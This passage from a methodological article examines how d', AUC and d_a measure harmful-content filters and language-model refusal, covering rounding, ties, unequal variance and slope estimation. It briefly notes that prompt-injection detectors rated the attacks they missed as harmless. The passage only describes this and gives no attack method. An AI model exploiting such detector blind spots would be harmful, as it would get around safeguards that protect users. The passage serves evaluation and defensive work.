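Rescaling can spread out scores that are close together, but not scores that are equal. Suppose a filter's log-odds have means of −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so d' is 2. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, its operator sets the threshold at a probability of 0.9987, and the filter then catches 37% of harmful items.

Now suppose the logs round scores to two decimal places. Every score from 0.995 upwards becomes 1.00, including those of 2% of the safe items and 48% of the harmful ones. The strictest threshold that still flags anything now has a false-alarm rate of 2%. The threshold with a 1% rate no longer exists, and no later adjustment of the scores can restore it. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) similarly notes that, for language models that answer science questions, recalibration cannot recover information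 that the scores no longer contain.

Number formats can cause this kind of loss too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, and scores between about 0.998 and 1 round to 1. Scores near 0 remain distinct. An operator can avoid most of the problem by computing the log-odds in a more precise format and storing those instead.

Scores that a model states in words are coarser still. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated confidence with a score computed from token probabilities. The two ranked examples similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But without reasoning, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the token score caught 30.6% of harmful items on average and the stated confidence only 10.0%. On XSTest, the hit rates were 94.9% for the token score and 0%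 for the stated confidence. The hit rate is zero when more than 1% of safe items share the highest stated confidence, because any threshold that flags something then exceeds the 1% false-alarm rate. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found a similar effect in grading answers. Precision and recall changed in steps as the threshold moved, both for stated confidences and for a language model acting as judge, because both produced only a few distinct values.

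Ties also lower the AUC-based d'. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation* sets out the usual convention, which counts a tied pair as half a correct pair. This is equivalent to joining neighbouring points on the ROC curve with straight lines. Gneiting and Vogel explain that choosing at random between two thresholds achieves any point on such a line. The normal model's curve lies above these lines, so the area under them is smaller.

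A yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case, because its ROC "curve" consists of one point and two straight lines, as *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* points out. The area under it is (H + 1 − F)/2. For the filter with a d' of 2, verdicts at the midpoint threshold have an H of 84.1% and an F of 15.9%. The area is then 0.841, and √2·z(0.841) is 1.41 instead of 2. At a stricter threshold, where F is 1% and H is 37%, the result is 0.67. An AUC calculated from verdicts therefore depends on the threshold. When only verdicts are available, z(H) − z(F) is a better choice, and it gives 2 in both cases because this filter fits the model.

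### The ceiling on AUC-based d'

The AUC-based d' is most useful when a model's yes-or-no answers hardly vary. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The score was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so hit and false-alarm rates would be poor measures of its ability. The scores still varied. On newspaper texts, for example, a trained version of Qwen3 had a d' of −1.01, so it tended to give higher "AI" scores to human texts than to AI texts.

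Laubrock calculated d' as √2·z(AUC). This formula gives infinity if every pair of one true and one false statement is in the right order, so Laubrock capped AUC at 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the number of items in the smaller group. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the cap is 0.995 and the highest possible d' is 3.64. With 748 of each, the highest possible d' is 4.54.

The cap hides differences between good detectors. A test with 100 items in each group has 10,000 pairs. A detector that gets one pair wrong has an AUC of 0.9999, which would give a d' of 5.26 without the cap. With the cap, every detector that gets 50 or fewer pairs wrong has a d' of 3.64. Laubrock therefore reported AUC instead of d' for nearly perfect classifiers.

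The ceiling also makes it risky to compare d' across test sets of different sizes. A perfect detector has a d' of 3.64 on the smaller set of statements and 4.54 on the larger one, and the difference of 0.9 is due only to the sizes of the sets. On a small enough set, the ceiling can affect ordinary filters too. With only eight harmful items, as in the set of requests that all 13 of Gupta and Tanwisuth's chat models answered, the ceiling would be 2.17.

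### Filters without a single score

All three calculations need a single score, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* calls the decision variable. Some filters have such a score but do not report it, and others do not have one.

A language model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives one operating point and no scores to rescale. This limitation applies to models that users can reach only through a service that returns text. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), written by the developers of a competing filter, argues that it also applies to Qwen3Guard, which writes its verdict as text. But Qwen3Guard's parameters are public, so anyone who runs it can read the token probabilities, and Lek and colleagues evaluated its ranking across all thresholds.

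Running such a model several times and counting the "unsafe" verdicts would give a score, but perhaps not a useful one. When Na reran the filter that writes out its reasoning, two runs on the same text agreed 97.5% of the time, so ten runs would usually produce ten identical verdicts.

Some filters have many scores. *PGuard* (2026) describes one with a separate threshold for each of 29 categories of harm. In one version, the thresholds for text requests range from 10% to 87%, so a score of 50% can lead to a flag in one category and not in another. An operator could make this filter stricter by lowering every threshold by five percentage points or by lowering each one by a tenth of its value. The two methods trace different ROC curves, so the AUC depends on which one the evaluator chooses.

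*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for Bangla, combines two kinds of score. It refuses a request if the probability of the class "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request for review if the uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, is at least 0.45. Suppose one request has probabilities of 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.40 and 0.30 for two other classes. Its uncertainty is 0.60, so it goes to review. A second request has 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for a single other class. Its uncertainty is 0.40, so the filter allows it, although it is more likely to be unsafe than the first. If review counts as a flag, no threshold on the probability of "unsafe" can reproduce these decisions.

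A cascade, in which one filter decides what a second one examines, has at least two thresholds. Na suggests a cascade in which a fast filter checks every response and passes doubtful cases to a slower reasoning model or a person. The effect on d' is easier to see in a simpler cascade that blocks an item only if both of its filters flag it. Suppose each filter has a d' of 2 and the two filters' scores are independent within each group, safe and harmful. The table gives two ways to reach an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

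| First filter: F, H | Second filter: F, H | Cascade: F, H | Cascade's operating-point d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 76% | 10%, 76% | 1%, 58% | 2.54 |
| 50%, 98% | 2%, 48% | 1%, 47% | 2.25 |

The same two filters catch 58% or 47% of harmful items at the same false-alarm rate, depending on how the operator sets their thresholds. The possible operating points fill an area instead of lying on one curve, so each d' in the table describes one pair of thresholds. A fair comparison between this cascade and a single filter would use the best pair for the false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

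## Unequal variance: why one filter's d' changes with its threshold

A filter's d' can change with its threshold even when its scores stay the same. If the scores of harmful items are more widely spread than those of safe items, raising the threshold raises d'. Two evaluators can therefore test the same filter on the same items at different thresholds, calculate d' correctly, and still disagree about how well the filter separates harmful content from safe content.

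### How d' moves with the threshold

Suppose that both distributions are normal, as before, but that their standard deviations may differ. Choose units in which the safe distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful distribution then has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. At a threshold t,

z(F) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

d'(t) = (μ − t)/σ + t = μ/σ + t(1 − 1/σ).

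If σ is 1, the last term is zero and d' equals μ at every threshold. If σ is above 1, d' grows by 1 − 1/σ each time the threshold rises by one unit. If σ is below 1, d' shrinks as the threshold rises.

This happens because d' measures the threshold's position in each distribution in units of that distribution's own standard deviation. When σ is 2, raising the threshold by one unit moves it up one standard deviation in the safe distribution but only half a standard deviation in the harmful one. z(F) falls by 1 and z(H) by 0.5, so d' rises by 0.5.

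Harmful items' scores are likely to be more spread out than safe items' scores because some harmful requests are blatant and others are mild or disguised. Suppose a harmful item's score is the sum of two independent parts: one that varies as much as safe items' scores do, and an extra amount for its harmfulness. Variances of independent parts add, so if safe scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the extra amount has a standard deviation of 0.75, the standard deviation of harmful scores is σ = √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein (2024), in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, cite several studies of human memory that found about the same ratio of standard deviations, with studied words in place of harmful items and new words in place of safe ones.

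The harmful distribution can also be the narrower one, for instance if a filter's safe traffic is very mixed and the attacks on it are much alike. Iris had a slightly higher d' at its looser threshold (2.49 against 2.44), as we would expect if its harmful distribution were narrower, but a gap that small may be due to chance.

The zROC, the plot of z(H) against z(F), makes the effect easier to see. Replacing t with −z(F) in the expression for z(H) gives

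z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F).

The filter's zROC is a straight line with slope s = 1/σ, the standard deviation for safe items divided by that for harmful items. A filter that cannot separate safe from harmful items has the zROC z(H) = z(F), and d' is the vertical distance from that line up to the zROC of the filter being measured. The two lines are parallel, so that d' is constant, only when s is 1. When s is below 1, d' increases towards the left, where thresholds are strict and false alarms are rare.

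The difference in d' between two thresholds of one filter is therefore (1 − s) times the difference in z(F). The table shows how much d' rises when a filter's operator makes its threshold stricter.

| Change in false-alarm rate | Rise in d' if s = 0.8 | Rise in d' if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 1% | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| From 5% to 0.1% | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| From 10% to 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.90 |

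The effect can make a weak detector appear to have no ability at all. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) give the example of an observer with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.5. This observer's d' is 0.67 at a threshold of 1, 0.33 at 0, and 0 at −1. A researcher who tested the observer at −1, a very lenient threshold, would conclude that the observer could not detect the signal, although the two distributions are the same in all three cases.

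### Two filters whose ROC curves cross

Suppose filter A's harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while filter B's have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Both filters' safe scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same threshold t gives both the same false-alarm rate. From the formula, A's d' is 1.5 + 0.5t, while B's is 2.5 at every threshold.

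| F | Threshold | H, filter A | H, filter B | d', filter A | d', filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 80% | 89% | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 75% | 80% | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 69% | 69% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 63% | 57% | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 48% | 28% | 3.05 | 2.50 |

The ROC curves cross where the two filters have the same z(H). Solving (3 − t)/2 = 2.5 − t gives t = 2, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate F of 2.3%. B is the better choice for an operator who can accept a higher rate than that, and A is better for one who needs a lower rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, A catches 482 of every 1,000 harmful items and B catches 278.

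Comparing d' values measured at different thresholds can pick the wrong filter in either direction. Suppose A's developer reports results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and B's developer at 5%. A has the higher d', 3.05 against 2.50, and the equal-variance model predicts that A would catch 92% of harmful items if its threshold were lowered to give a 5% false-alarm rate. A would actually catch 75%, fewer than B's 80%. If the developers swapped false-alarm rates, A's d' would be 2.32 and B would seem better. An operator who needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then expect A to catch 22% of harmful items, but it would actually catch 48%, far more than B.

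AUC doesn't show which filter is better for an operator at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% either. It is 0.91 for A and 0.96 for B, which reflects B's lead over most of the range of false-alarm rates.

Under the normal model, the ROC curves of any two filters with different values of s cross somewhere, as those of filters A and B do, because their zROCs are straight lines with different slopes. The crossing doesn't matter in practice if it lies at a false-alarm rate that nobody would use. If two filters have the same slope, their zROCs are parallel and one filter is better at every false-alarm rate. But if that slope is not 1, each filter's d' changes with its threshold, so comparing d' values measured at different thresholds can still mislead.

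### More data make the false difference more certain

A larger test set does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the hit and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold more precise. With 10,000 safe and 10,000 harmful items, a 95% confidence interval for filter A's d' would run from about 2.27 to 2.37 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and from about 2.86 to 3.23 at 0.1%. With 100,000 of each, the intervals would be 2.31 to 2.34 and 2.99 to 3.10. An evaluator who thought these results came from two different filters would become more confident, as the test set grew, that the one with the 0.1% false-alarm rate was better.

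Psychologists face this problem when they compare two conditions of an experiment, such as two ways of studying a list of words. *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (Rotello, Masson and Verde, 2008) simulated such experiments to find how often a statistical test would report a difference in sensitivity that did not exist. It tested five indices that need only one pair of rates, including d' and percent correct. False findings were often far too common, and were rarest when the index suited the distributions that generated the data.

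Levi and colleagues repeated and extended these simulations. For each simulated participant, they drew one set of memory signals for old words and one for new words. They then applied two sets of criteria to the same signals, one stricter than the other by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 standard deviations of the new-word distribution. The two conditions therefore differed only in the criterion. They compared the participants' d' in the two conditions using a test at the 5% significance level, which should give a significant result about 5% of the time if the index is valid. They ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of distribution, criteria, number of participants and number of trials.

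When the two distributions were normal with equal variance, d' gave false findings about 5% of the time, as it should. When the old-word distribution was 25% wider, the rate rose with the number of participants and trials. With 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, it reached 100% for the two larger shifts and at least 98% for the smallest.

These figures measure how reliably the test detects the false difference, which is small. At s = 0.8, a shift of half a standard deviation changes d' by only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Small experiments usually miss a difference of that size, but large ones almost always detect it. At s = 0.5, the same shift would change d' by 0.25, and filter operators often move thresholds much further than half a standard deviation.

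Going back to the simpler index H − F, which ranks detectors in the same order as balanced accuracy, would not have solved the problem. Levi and colleagues also tested this index and found that it produced too many false findings with normal distributions, even when their variances were equal. It was valid only when the signals followed rectangular distributions, in which every value within a range is equally likely.

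The best-performing index was d_a, the distance between the means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. For filter A, d_a is 1.90 at every threshold. Calculating d_a requires an estimate of s, which the researchers obtained from simulated confidence ratings. With d_a, the rate of false findings stayed near 5% for most combinations with normal distributions, whether or not the variances were equal. The rate rose to about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials each, because 64 trials were too few to estimate the slope well.

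### The same error in people

A simulation can show what would happen if the variances were unequal, but only for distributions the researcher chooses. Levi and colleagues therefore ran a memory experiment, reported in the second part of *Stop using d′ and start using da*. Each participant studied 63 words and then rated 126 words on a six-point scale from confidently new to confidently old. They did this twice, with different words each time. The instructions implied that about 30% of the words were old in one test and about 70% in the other, though half were old in both.

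The instructions raised the share of words people called "old" from 40.6% to 60%. They did not seem to change how well people remembered, since the average ROC curves from the two tests coincided. The average zROC slope was 0.799. The researchers then randomly sorted the 960 participants into experiments of various sizes, did this 5,000 times, and counted how often each index showed a significant difference between the two tests.

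| Participants per experiment | d' | H − F | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 23.7% | 27.0% | 6.1% |
| 96 | 45.4% | 51.8% | 8.9% |
| 192 | 79.0% | 85.5% | 14.6% |

With 192 participants, a researcher using d' would have reported an effect on memory in nearly four out of five experiments. The rate for d_a also rises above 5%, which Levi and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating each person's slope from five points or fewer. Alternatively, the instructions may have had a slight real effect on memory. All the experiments drew on the same 960 people, so a small difference in that pool would recur across experiments, and overlapping average curves do not rule it out. In either case, d' produced far more significant results than d_a from the same answers.

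In perception experiments, unequal variance seems to make d' too high on average as well as unstable. Miyoshi and colleagues reanalysed 11 datasets in which a total of 1,152 people said whether a faint pattern or letter was present. They estimated each person's σ twice, once from confidence ratings and once from response times, treating faster answers as more confident. The average σ was 1.52 from confidence and 1.43 from response times. The average d' was 1.85, which was 29% higher than the average d_a from confidence (1.43) and 36% higher than the average d_a from response times (1.36).

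d' overstated sensitivity more for people with stricter criteria, as the formula predicts. The correlation between a person's c and the amount by which their d' exceeded their d_a averaged 0.59 across the datasets for confidence and 0.53 for response times.

Unequal variance may not explain the whole gap. Miyoshi and colleagues point out that people's confidence and speed are often less informative about whether an answer is right than the theory assumes, which would also lower d_a. In three of the datasets, the experimenters also adjusted the difficulty during the task. Mixing easy and hard signals widens their distribution, and two of these three datasets had relatively large values of σ. A filter test set that mixes blatant harmful requests with carefully disguised ones could have a wide harmful distribution for the same reason.

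Miyoshi and colleagues add that equal variance is a safer assumption when people choose between two patterns, such as upward and downward motion, than when they judge whether a pattern is present. A harmfulness filter is more like the second case, because it is meant to detect something that harmful items contain and safe ones lack. This is only an analogy, but it gives some reason to check the variances before trusting a filter's d'.

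### Comparing filters at the same false-alarm rate

A defender of d' can reply that these errors all come from comparing filters at different operating points. If two filters have the same false-alarm rate, their d' values differ only in z(H), which rises with H, so the filter with the higher hit rate also has the higher d'. This is true whatever the variances are, and even if the distributions are not normal. In every row of the table for filters A and B, the same filter has the higher hit rate and the higher d'.

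The reply is correct, but it makes d' largely unnecessary. At a matched false-alarm rate, the hit rates already rank the filters, and an operator can understand "63% against 57%" more easily than "2.66 against 2.50". The ranking also applies only at the false-alarm rate the evaluator used. B's better result at 5% doesn't show which filter is better at 0.1%, however large the test set.

d' does help when the false-alarm rates differ slightly. Suppose that, because of tied scores, an evaluator can set one filter to a false-alarm rate of 1% but the other only to 1.2%, a gap of 0.07 in z(F). Comparing hit rates alone overstates the second filter's performance by s × 0.07 on the z(H) scale, while comparing d' understates it by (1 − s) × 0.07. At s = 0.8 these errors are 0.055 and 0.014, so the error from d' is about a quarter as large. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, and below that comparing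 hit rates is more accurate. If s is above 1, both methods overstate the second filter's performance, but d' does so by less.

A large mismatch in false-alarm rates is more serious, because the error is proportional to the gap in z(F). For example, WildGuard and ShieldGemma tie on d', but WildGuard flagged 33% of the safe texts and ShieldGemma only 12%. Under equal variance, ShieldGemma would match WildGuard's 74% hit rate if it also flagged 33% of the safe texts. At that false-alarm rate, it would catch about 69% of the harmful texts if its zROC had a slope of 0.8, and only about 60% if the slope were 0.5.

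### How much of a measured difference could be false?

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, changing the system prompt mainly moved the criterion c. If the variances were unequal, some of the differences in d' between prompts could be by-products of those shifts.

The size of the by-product follows from the zROC. Raising the threshold by one unit lowers z(F) by 1 and z(H) by s. This raises c by (1 + s)/2 and d' by 1 − s. A shift of Δc in the criterion therefore creates a false change in d' of

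Δd' = [2(1 − s)/(1 + s)] × Δc.

The factor in front of Δc is 0 when s is 1, 0.22 when s is 0.8 and 0.67 when s is 0.5. Decidables' *Unequal Variance*, an online tutorial, warns about the pattern this produces. If a researcher measures several conditions that differ only in the criterion, d' and c seem to vary together, and the researcher may look for a mental process that links them even though the apparent link comes only from using the wrong model.

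The answering and refusal prompts gave the highest and lowest average c that Gupta and Tanwisuth found, so no two families of prompts can differ in average c by more than 0.251. The table compares the false differences in d' that a shift of that size could create, if every model has the same slope, with the differences they reported.

| Comparison | Shift in c | False difference in d', s = 0.8 | False difference in d', s = 0.5 | Reported difference in d' |
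|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts minus evidence prompts | at most 0.251 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Answering prompts minus clarifying prompts | at most 0.251 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Explicit prompts with a fallback minus vague prompts | −0.143 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

For the prompt families, the false difference has the same sign as the reported one, because answering prompts made models most reluctant to refuse and a stricter criterion raises d' when s is below 1. At s = 0.8, this effect could account for at most about three-tenths of either reported difference. At s = 0.5, it could account for most of the first and nearly all of the second, but only if evidence and clarifying prompts made models almost as ready to refuse as refusal prompts did. Unequal variance could explain all of the 0.21 difference only if s were about 0.41 or less.

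Clearer prompts lowered c, which should have lowered d' slightly if s was below 1, but d' rose by 0.05. Correcting for the shift in c would make the rise about 0.08 at s = 0.8 or 0.15 at s = 0.5. Clearer prompts may have helped the models tell unsafe requests from safe ones a little more than the published analysis suggests. However, the original rise was not statistically significant, and the correction does not make the estimate more precise.

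The main finding, that system prompts change readiness to refuse more than the ability to recognise unsafe requests, holds at either slope. Correcting for unequal variance would shrink the already small effect of prompt family on d' and only slightly increase the effect of clarity.

Unequal variance can distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between prompts, because the criterion c varied far more across models than across prompts. Partial η² for c was .942 for the choice of model and .286 for the prompt family. Three of the open-weight models that answered the same 850 requests had similar d' values: 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.94 for Qwen 3.6 and 2.82 for Gemma 4 12B. If s were 0.8, a difference of 0.9 in c would be enough to create the whole 0.20 gap between the two Gemma models. If s were 0.5, a difference of 0.3 would be enough, which is only slightly more than the average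 shift between answering and refusal prompts.

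## Measuring the variance ratio and correcting for it

An operator who has a filter's scores on a labelled test set can estimate the zROC slope s, which is the ratio of the two standard deviations, instead of assuming equal variance. The operator can then use the index d_a in place of d'. If both distributions are normal, d_a is the same at every threshold.

### Estimating the slope

The procedure has six steps:

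1. Label a set of items as safe or harmful and run the filter on all of them.
2. Choose at least three thresholds, spread over the false-alarm rates that matter for the filter's use.
3. Count H and F at each threshold and convert them to z(H) and z(F).
4. Plot z(H) against z(F) and look for a bend.
5. Fit the slope by maximum likelihood.
6. Resample the items to get an interval for the slope, and see whether it contains 1.

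The table applies the third step to filter A, whose harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

| F | H | z(F) | z(H) | z(H) − 0.5 × z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | −1.28 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 1% | 63% | −2.33 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| 0.1% | 48% | −3.09 | −0.05 | 1.50 |

Between the first and last rows, z(H) falls by 0.90 and z(F) by 1.81, so the slope s is 0.5. The middle point lies on the same line. The last column gives the line's height where z(F) is 0, which is 1.5. The harmful distribution therefore has a standard deviation of 1/0.5 = 2 and a mean of 1.5 × 2 = 3.

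The fifth step uses maximum likelihood because real points scatter around the line. The thresholds divide the scores into bins, and the model predicts the share of items in each bin. For harmful items, the share between thresholds t₁ and t₂ is Φ((t₂ − μ)/σ) − Φ((t₁ − μ)/σ). For safe items, the same formula applies with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Maximum likelihood finds the μ, σ and thresholds that make the observed counts most probable. With k thresholds there are 2k independent counts and k + 2 unknowns, so the model always fits two thresholds perfectly, and testing it requires at least three.

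Ordinary regression on the zROC is simpler, but it treats the points as independent. They aren't, because every item that passes a strict threshold also passes the looser ones. Whiteford, Goh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* that the result also depends on the direction of the regression. For example, if the line explains 90% of the variation and minimising errors in z(H) gives a slope of 0.80, minimising errors in z(F) gives 0.89.

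Whiteford and colleagues applied the test to students who heard a melody twice, then a third melody, and chose one of five answers from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The average slope for 74 students was 0.794. They resampled the 74 slopes 10,000 times and obtained a 95% interval of 0.719 to 0.863. Because this interval excludes 1, they rejected equal variance.

An evaluator with one filter has only one slope, so they must resample items instead to get an interval, drawing safe and harmful items separately and refitting the line each time. Related items should stay together in each draw. For example, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a model's two answers to the same request together. The test set in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has 300 base requests with two paraphrases each. Treating these as 900 separate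 requests would make the interval too narrow if a model tends to respond the same way to all three versions.

Estimating the slope precisely requires a fairly large test set. Even if the scores were normal and the evaluator used them directly, the standard error of ln(s) would be √(1/(2n₀) + 1/(2n₁)) for n₀ safe and n₁ harmful items. With 100 of each, a slope of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.97. With 1,000 of each, the interval would be about 0.75 to 0.85. Intervals from binned counts are wider.

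### Bends in the line

A straight zROC is evidence that some rescaling makes both distributions normal. If the zROC bends, no single slope describes the filter, and extrapolating to stricter thresholds can be inaccurate.

Suppose 70% of harmful items are blatant, with a mean score of 3, and the other 30% are so well disguised that they score exactly like safe items. Safe items have a mean of 0, and every group has a standard deviation of 1. The filter catches 73% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 16%, and it catches 60% at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. A line through these two points on the zROC has a slope of 0.38 and predicts a hit rate of 43% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The true hit rate is 33%, because the zROC becomes steeper once the threshold rises into the range of the blatant items' scores.

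R², the share of variation a line explains, is a poor test for such bends. A straight line fitted to this filter's plot at six thresholds from −1 to 4 has an R² of 0.98, even though its scores for harmful content have two peaks. Comparing the slopes of the left and right halves of the plot is more informative.

There is some reason to expect humps like these. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% between conditions, but the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. A separate group of unrecognised attacks would produce this pattern, but so would a single wide distribution of log-odds, because converting log-odds to probabilities compresses both extremes. The shape of the zROC can help distinguish the two.

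Labelling errors also distort the slope. Filter B has a d' of 2.5 at every threshold and a slope of 1. If 1% of the items labelled safe are really harmful, its apparent false-alarm rate at the strictest threshold in the earlier table rises from 0.1% to 0.38%. The slope between that threshold and the 10% threshold rises to 1.26. An evaluator should therefore read the highest-scoring "safe" items before concluding that the variances differ.

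### Rates of 0 and 1

Hautus's procedure of adding half an item to all four cells, which keeps z finite when a rate is 0 or 1, is known as the log-linear correction:

H = (hits + 0.5)/(harmful items + 1) and F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(safe items + 1).

With the correction, the highest possible d' depends on the size of the test. Gupta and Tanwisuth used it, so a chat model that answered each request once and made no mistakes would have a d' of 6.02 on their full set of 850 requests but only 3.57 on the 28 that all the models answered.

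The correction can also bend a zROC. Suppose filter A flags none of 1,000 safe items at thresholds of 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The corrected z(F) is −3.29 at all three, while the hit rate falls from 40% to 31% to 23%. The three points line up vertically at the left of the plot, and a regression line that includes them will be too steep.

Levi and colleagues did not correct rates of 0 or 1 in their simulations, because each correction adds an assumption about the distributions. They dropped those points instead and excluded simulated participants with fewer than three points left in either condition. When this excluded many participants, d_a sometimes gave too many false findings. Maximum likelihood usually avoids the problem, because an empty bin adds nothing to the likelihood and the other bins still determine the fit.

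### Indices that allow for unequal variance

An evaluator can calculate d_a from the slope and any one point on the zROC:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

The bracket is the height of the zROC where z(F) is 0, so it is the same at every point on the line. This height is in units of the harmful standard deviation, and multiplying by the square root converts it to units of the root mean square of the two standard deviations. For filter A, d_a is √(2/1.25) × 1.5 = 1.90 at all three points in the table. For filter B, s is 1, so the square root is 1 and d_a equals its d' of 2.5.

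A related index, A_z, is the area under the ROC curve that the fitted normal distributions imply:

A_z = Φ(d_a/√2).

The empirical AUC instead counts the pairs of one harmful and one safe item that the filter ranks correctly.

| Index | Data it needs | Assumption about the scores | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' | One pair of rates | Normal with equal variance | 2.14 to 3.05 | 2.50 |
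| d_a | One pair of rates and the slope | Normal on some common scale | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| A_z | One pair of rates and the slope | Normal on some common scale | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Empirical AUC | Scores of all items | None about their shape | 0.91 | 0.96 |

d_a assumes normality, although Whiteford and colleagues call it nonparametric. When Levi and colleagues drew signals from rectangular distributions, d_a usually gave false findings more than 5% of the time. Estimating the slope also adds some error. In most of their equal-variance simulations, d' gave fewer false findings than d_a.

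Whiteford and colleagues suggest that researchers may prefer a simpler index, the average of z(H) over all thresholds minus the average of z(F). This index equals the average d' across those thresholds, so it still depends on which thresholds the evaluator picks. For filter A, it is 2.62 at false-alarm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but 1.80 at 50%, 30% and 10%.

Biometrics researchers who test systems for matching eye scans or fingerprints use a "decidability index", which applies the definition of d_a directly to the means and standard deviations of the raw scores. Unlike a d_a calculated from the zROC, it therefore changes with the scale of the scores. For the filter whose d' fell from 2 to 0.92 when its scores changed from log-odds to odds, the decidability index would fall by the same amount.

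None of these indices solves the problem of crossing ROC curves. Like AUC, d_a ranks B first, although A is better at every false-alarm rate below 2.3%. That region covers only 2.3% of the ROC plot's width, so A's lead there contributes less than 0.002 to the difference in area, while B's lead elsewhere contributes 0.053.

*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) warns that two filters can have the same AUC but very different hit rates at the threshold an operator needs. For example, filter A and an equal-variance filter with a d' of 1.90 both have an AUC of 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, filter A catches 48% of harmful items and the equal-variance filter catches 12%.

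It is therefore more useful to publish the slope and the height of the line than d_a alone. From these, an operator can calculate the hit rate at any false-alarm rate within the tested range:

H = Φ(height + s × z(F)).

For filter A at 0.1%, this gives Φ(1.5 − 0.5 × 3.09), or 48%.

### Slopes measured on language models

Cacioli's March 2026 study of temperature measured slopes for language models, though for confidence in factual answers rather than harmfulness. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its tokens. Correct answers correspond to harmful items here, and wrong answers to safe ones. Cacioli's summary reports slopes from 0.52 to 0.84, so scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cacioli suggests that correct answers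 include both well-learned and barely learned facts, while wrong answers cluster in between.

One of the fitted indices in that study cannot correctly summarize the ROC curve. For Mistral at a temperature of 1, d_a was 1.97 and AUC was 0.713. A d_a of 1.97 implies an AUC of about 0.92, and an AUC of 0.713 implies a d_a of about 0.80. The slope s cannot explain the discrepancy, because A_z = Φ(d_a/√2) holds for every s. The problem does not show in the bootstrap interval for d_a, 1.74 to 2.31, because each resample is fitted by the same method and can repeat its error.

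Cacioli reported that Mistral's d_a depended on how the analysis binned the scores. Equal-width bins left some nearly empty, which inflated d_a, and Cacioli preferred bins with equal numbers of answers for this model. A direct fit of the unequal-variance model also did not match the zROC slopes, particularly for the two models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the scores were not quite normally distributed.

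*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up, reanalysed the same answers and added a fourth model. It used eight bins of roughly equal size and the formula for d_a above. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, at a temperature of 1. The last column is √2·z(AUC).

| Model | Slope, first study | Slope, follow-up | d_a, follow-up | AUC, follow-up | d_a implied by AUC |
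|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.35 | 0.833 | 1.37 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.792 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3 Base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 0.847 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | not tested | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 1.00 |

In the follow-up, d_a and AUC agree to within 0.03. But all four slopes are higher, and the one for Llama 3 Base has moved from below 1 to above it. The slopes were in the same order on the second set of questions, so they seem to reflect something about the models.

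Part of the change came from fixing the marking program, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because it rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. The fix lowered Mistral's d_a from 1.48 to 1.12, but it explains little of the change in slopes, because Cacioli had already obtained slopes of 0.86, 0.81 and 1.18 for the three original models with the old marks. The new bins may explain more, but the first study had found its Llama results stable when the bins changed.

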